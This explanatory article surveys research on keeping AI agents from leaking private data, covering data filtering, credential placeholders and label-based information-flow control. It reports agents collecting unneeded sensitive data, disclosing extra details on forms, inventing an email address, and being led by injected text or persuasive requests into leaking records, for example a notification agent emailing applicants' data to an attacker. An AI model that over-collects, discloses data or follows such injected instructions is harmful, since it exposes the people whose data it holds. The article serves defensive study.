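Permissions often cover a whole mailbox or file, so a separate step can select the fields a task needs. AirGapAgent uses one model to filter the user's data and another to do the task with what remains, according to *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). For Maya, the filter might pass on her free hours and the travel time to the clinic.

The filter should select the data before it reads anything from Tom. Otherwise, he could get it to release the diagnosis by convincing it that he needs it. Because the filter is also a model, it can still select the wrong data.

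### How much agents collect

Agents that choose which data to retrieve often collect more than they need. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, gave ten agents 1,182 invented tasks and defined the minimum data for each, counting an item only if the agent couldn't complete the task without it. In one task, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a national identity number and a home address.

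With no attacker involved, the agents collected unnecessary sensitive data in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Models that completed more tasks generally collected more, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both completed about 86% of tasks, while GPT-5.1 over-collected in 21% of cases and Sonnet 4 in 52%. An agent evidently doesn't have to over-collect to be useful. Every test case included a particular temptation to over-collect, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary work, and none of the ten models is current.

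Collecting data isn't yet a leak, because nobody else has received it. An instruction to avoid unnecessary data reduced over-collection in all five models tested, but more than half of it remained. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, over-collection fell from 48% to 36% of cases. A tool that can return only the two laboratory results would prevent this mistake whatever the model requested.

### Keeping passwords out of the context

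A password is easier to withhold from an agent than most data, because the agent only needs to use it, not read it. If Maya's assistant has to log in to the clinic's website, it can write a placeholder such as "clinic PIN" in the login request. A separate program replaces the placeholder with the real PIN just before the request is sent.

The program that replaces the placeholder with the PIN must do so only in requests to the clinic's login page. If it did so in any request, hostile text could make the assistant send the PIN to an attacker's site. The program should also check the site's response for the PIN, since some websites' error messages repeat what the user typed.

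This arrangement keeps the PIN out of the assistant's reasoning, logs and memory, and out of the prompts it sends to a model provider, where Dragos found thieves collecting keys. It also prevents the statistical leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, because nothing the assistant reads depends on the PIN.

Hiding Maya's PIN from the assistant doesn't protect the data behind the login. Someone who hijacks the assistant can't learn the PIN but may still be able to use the login to read her medical records. A login that shows only appointment times would limit the damage.

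### When a form asks for more

Limiting the data an agent starts with does little if the agent can fetch the rest. Cheong and colleagues had agents apply for jobs, return purchases, book travel and fill in medical forms. The user gave each agent a summary that lacked one detail the form required. That detail was in other files or account pages, which the user hadn't provided for the task but the agent could open.

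While looking for the missing detail, the agent could come across a lot of other private material. Text in the website's optional fields then suggested that extra information would help. The site contained no hidden text and no instructions to abandon the task.

Cheong and colleagues summarise the result as about 37% unauthorised disclosure. This figure combines two averages over completed tasks and isn't the share of tasks with a leak. The agents scored 36% on a measure of how many kinds of private data they revealed and how sensitive these were, and they revealed 39% of the available details about other people, such as travelling companions.

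The paper calls the missing detail the main cause, but the evidence is mixed. Supplying that detail usually reduced disclosure, but in the travel task it led several models to disclose more. In the job application, some models invented an email address instead of looking for the real one. The website's suggestions increased disclosure even when no detail was missing.

The researchers then told the agents which sources they could use and which fields they could fill in. The paper reports that 77% of completed tasks still involved a disclosure, but also that the agents completed 29.8% of all tasks, and 23.3% without disclosing anything. If both figures cover the same runs, only about 22% of completed tasks involved a disclosure, and the 77% seems to include every failed task. The instruction therefore protected privacy better than the paper suggests, but the agents left most tasks unfinished.

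Checking the form just before submission worked better. A second model compared the completed form with the user's summary and cleared any optional field whose contents didn't come from the summary. Across three models, this reduced the disclosure score from 32.4% to 1.2% without lowering task completion.

However, the check never clears a field that the form's code marks as required. The attacker controls the form, so they could mark the sensitive fields as required.

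Cheong and colleagues conclude that data minimisation and narrow permissions aren't sufficient. Their experiments support a more limited conclusion, because the researchers restricted the agents only through instructions and never removed their access to the other sources. An agent without that access couldn't have disclosed the contents of those sources.

### Labels for readers and for trust

Some tasks require an agent to use private data and outside text together. Information-flow control makes this safer by attaching labels to data and checking them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for agents in which a label records who may read the data and whether it comes from a trusted source.

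The labels come from the tools that fetch the data. An email's permitted readers, for example, could be its sender and recipients. When a model writes something based on sources A and B, the result gets a combined label:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B)

The result is trusted only if A and B are both trusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a context window affected an output, so the system treats all of them as if they did.

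Suppose Maya's insurer emails her and the clinic with a question about her treatment, and she asks her assistant to answer the clinic. Her sister may also read the health note:

| Material | Who may read it | Trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Health note | Maya, the clinic, her sister | Yes |
| Insurer's email | Maya, the clinic, the insurer | No |
| Reply based on both | Maya, the clinic | No |

Before the assistant sends the reply, ordinary code applies two rules. First, every recipient must be a permitted reader:

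recipients ⊆ readers(reply)

The reply can therefore go to the clinic. It can't go to the insurer, who isn't allowed to read the note, or to Maya's sister, who isn't allowed to read the email. Second, untrusted text must not have influenced the decision to send the reply or the choice of recipient. If the insurer's email contains an instruction to copy in another address, the program blocks it.

Preventing oversharing requires the first rule, but some systems let an agent send data if it satisfies either rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this looser policy, which treats a disclosure as intentional if no untrusted text influenced it. The policy stops an outsider from stealing data, but it would let Maya's assistant tell Tom her diagnosis by mistake if everything the assistant had read was trusted.

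### Hiding data from the planner

Under these rules, if Maya's assistant is an ordinary agent, reading the insurer's email makes its whole context untrusted, so it can no longer decide to send anything. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool without reading its contents.

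If the task requires reading the email, a second model can read it. This model has no tools, so hostile text in the email can't make it send anything. The main model can ask it to summarise the email and put the summary in another variable, without seeing the text itself. The main model can also open a variable, but then its context takes on the variable's label.

A fixed-format answer is safer for the main model to read than free text. If the main model only needs to know whether an email requests a meeting, the second model can answer yes or no. One bit is too little to carry hostile instructions, so a policy may allow the main model to act on it. An attacker can still influence which answer the second model gives.

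Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. These completion rates are averages over the four kinds of work:

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, without label checks | 61% | 21 |
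| FIDES, with label checks | 50% | 0 |

(The counts leave out cases that the researchers judged the benchmark had wrongly scored as successful.)

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, but it completed 34 points fewer than an unprotected agent. That gap is probably smaller with current models, since OpenAI's o1 used the variables better than GPT-4o and both models are now old.

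The test also made labelling easier than it would be in practice. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if the benchmark placed an attack there, but an operator can't know in advance where attacks will appear. They left fixed-format answers out of the tested version, and they counted successful injections, so the results don't show how much FIDES reduces oversharing.

Costa and colleagues normally check labels before tool calls and treat replies to the user as harmless. In EchoLeak, however, the reply contained the image URL that carried the data out, so an operator whose chat program loads external images would need to check replies too. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES to developers in the company's Agent Framework.

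### CaMeL and teams of agents

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's plan before any model reads outside text. In an example from *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder. The main model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has a second model extract the address, and sends the reminder.

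A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. It can therefore detect that the address came from an untrusted email and prompt the user before sending anything to an unknown address. In Willison's earlier two-model design, proposed in 2023, hostile text couldn't change the plan but could still replace Bob's address.

CaMeL also lets the user keep more data private. The company running the main model receives only the user's request, and the second model may be small enough to run on the user's computer. Anyone who stole prompts from that company would then get much less private data. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features of Python make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information flows, and suggests writing the plans in a simpler language.

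According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But when teams of agents did professional tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), using CaMeL for each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

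In a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but most of that reduction came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, although stronger attacks might have worked.

The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of an instruction. In a separate demonstration, a coordinator's request to a notification agent included a summary of job applicants, which contained a hostile instruction from the database. The notification agent's main model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the hostile instruction too and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

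Peters-Gill and colleagues solved this by separating instructions from data in messages between agents. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool, and labels stay attached to data when it moves to another agent. Hostile text then failed to redirect the agents in all 949 attempts on each model, but task completion on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers set no policies on who could receive which data, so their results don't measure oversharing.

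### Persuasive recipients

A recipient may get private information without using hostile instructions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose prompts told them to verify who was asking and get consent before sharing anything. In one scenario, a man's former wife wants his mental-health diagnosis from an agent that has it. She invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared page rather than asking for the diagnosis.

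She can also give the agent a list of real and invented records and ask it to delete the invented ones, which leaves the real ones on the page. In a third attack, she asks for a one-word reply by email and puts the request for details on a shared page. Against one of the prompts, these attacks obtained 44% to 76% of the sensitive items. The agents often didn't recognise that they were being asked for information, so they never started the consent procedure.

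The researchers' defence, FlowSeal, runs its checks outside the agent. The operator registers sensitive records with their owners and permitted recipients, and code tracks which records the agent has read. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, the code checks the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks forbidden ones. For any other recipient, a separate model receives the relevant records and the proposed text and decides whether the text reveals anything from those records.

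FlowSeal reduced leaks to between 0.5% and 2.3% of items in the three attacks. It cost $0.109 per run, compared with $0.092 for an unprotected agent, and took 37% longer. The researchers also removed or changed parts of it to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Items leaked through the shared page | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt defence | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
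| Without its instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the check on tool calls | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| All unknown recipients blocked | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| All unknown recipients allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The last two rows show how much FlowSeal depends on the separate model. With only the destination labels, the agent either completed nothing or leaked a quarter of the items. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if this model makes a mistake. The separate model is harder to manipulate than the agent because it doesn't read the conversation. Removing the agent's instructions raised leaks from 0.5% to 8.8%, so they matter more than the paper's description of them as "not security-critical" implies.

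FlowSeal also prevented many legitimate disclosures. When the owner of the data was willing to consent, the agent shared only 32.7% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences tested. The agent also asked for consent less often, so people frequently had no chance to make the choices FlowSeal is meant to enforce.

Shim and colleagues didn't test FIDES, but they argue that it would be vulnerable to the same attacks because it leaves enforcement to the language model. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' account, in which ordinary code checks the labels.

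### When labels spread

The strict rule for combining labels causes a problem in Maya's original task. Once the assistant has read the health note, it can send what it writes only to people who may read the note, so it can't even ask Tom, "Could we do Friday at ten?"

Labels also become more restrictive as an agent reads more. Suppose each of Maya's colleagues is allowed to read 80% of her documents, chosen independently. The chance that a particular colleague is allowed to read all ten documents in a context window is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Trust labels become more restrictive in the same way. In AgentDojo's messaging tasks, label checks reduced the ordinary agent's completion rate from 93% to 20%.

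Finer labels, such as separate ones for the clinic's address, the diagnosis and the PIN in the note, let the assistant use the address without taking on the restrictions of the other two. Costa and colleagues also mention research that identifies which inputs affected an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone.

The assistant could also keep the note in a variable and ask the second model whether the clinic is less than 15, 15 to 30, 30 to 60 or more than 60 minutes away. An answer with k options reveals at most log₂ k bits, so this one reveals at most two. But 14 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. In FIDES, combining several yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so the operator would need a separate limit on the number of questions about each secret.

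### Writing the policies

Someone has to choose the labels and rules. Existing access lists are a starting point, but they don't record every norm that matters in contextual integrity. If Maya tells the assistant to explain her absence to Tom, her instruction changes the permitted readers for that message only.

Willison worries about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, and says he struggles with them after two decades in the field. Companies can set sensible defaults, but every exception takes someone's time. If policies are too strict, people may grant broad permissions to get their work done.

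### What an approved message can still reveal

A label records who may receive information, but not whether they need it. If Nora had permission to read the user's whole to-do list, the label check would have let all twelve items through. Data minimisation and recipient-specific filters are therefore still useful after a company adopts information-flow control.

Labels are better at catching data sent to the wrong audience. In the PixelLeak cases, a label could have limited each screenshot to people with access to the private project. A check of that label would then have stopped the agent from uploading the screenshot to a public repository.

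An approved message can also depend on a secret it doesn't contain. FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that passes directly into an output. It doesn't cover what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions, their timing, or the length of its messages.

Preventing all such inferences would mean banning the agent from taking any action an outsider can see once it has used private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. Hiding the note in a variable keeps the diagnosis from influencing the main model's wording, as long as the model never opens the variable or receives an answer based on it. A model that has read the note can leave faint traces of the diagnosis in text that passes a checker. Differentially private generation can limit those traces, though with the drawbacks already described.

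### Asking a person

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it, which is less disruptive than asking about every action. In Kolluri and colleagues' tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across all the tasks it completed. Adding label checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19.

Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the agent the rules so it can plan around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50% for FIDES and 24% for the ordinary agent. With the newer o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed nearly as many tasks.

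Prudentia asks the user for approval less often partly because it asks about data instead of actions. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can mark the whole email as trusted instead of approving each job. Each decision then matters more, because a mistake lets hostile text influence all ten actions. Prudentia doesn't let users lift privacy restrictions in a similar way, because whether someone should receive private data depends too much on the situation.

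These figures measure how often the agent asks, but Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. They cite research on confirmation fatigue, the tendency to approve frequent prompts without careful thought. The people who missed the hostile instructions in project documentation provide only indirect evidence, because they weren't deciding whether to approve a particular message.

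Even careful reviewers will miss some leaks, and an attacker who can trigger many requests needs only one approval. Reviewers will probably catch more of them if the approval prompt shows the full message, its recipients and where the private data came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels, which an attacker can't alter, but they haven't tested such a display.

The timing of the request also matters. Cheong and colleagues argue that people tend to confirm a completed form if they see it just before submission, and by then the agent has already read the private files. They recommend asking before the agent opens a new source. Maya could then refuse access to her health note while the assistant was still looking for a free slot, and the diagnosis would never enter its context window.
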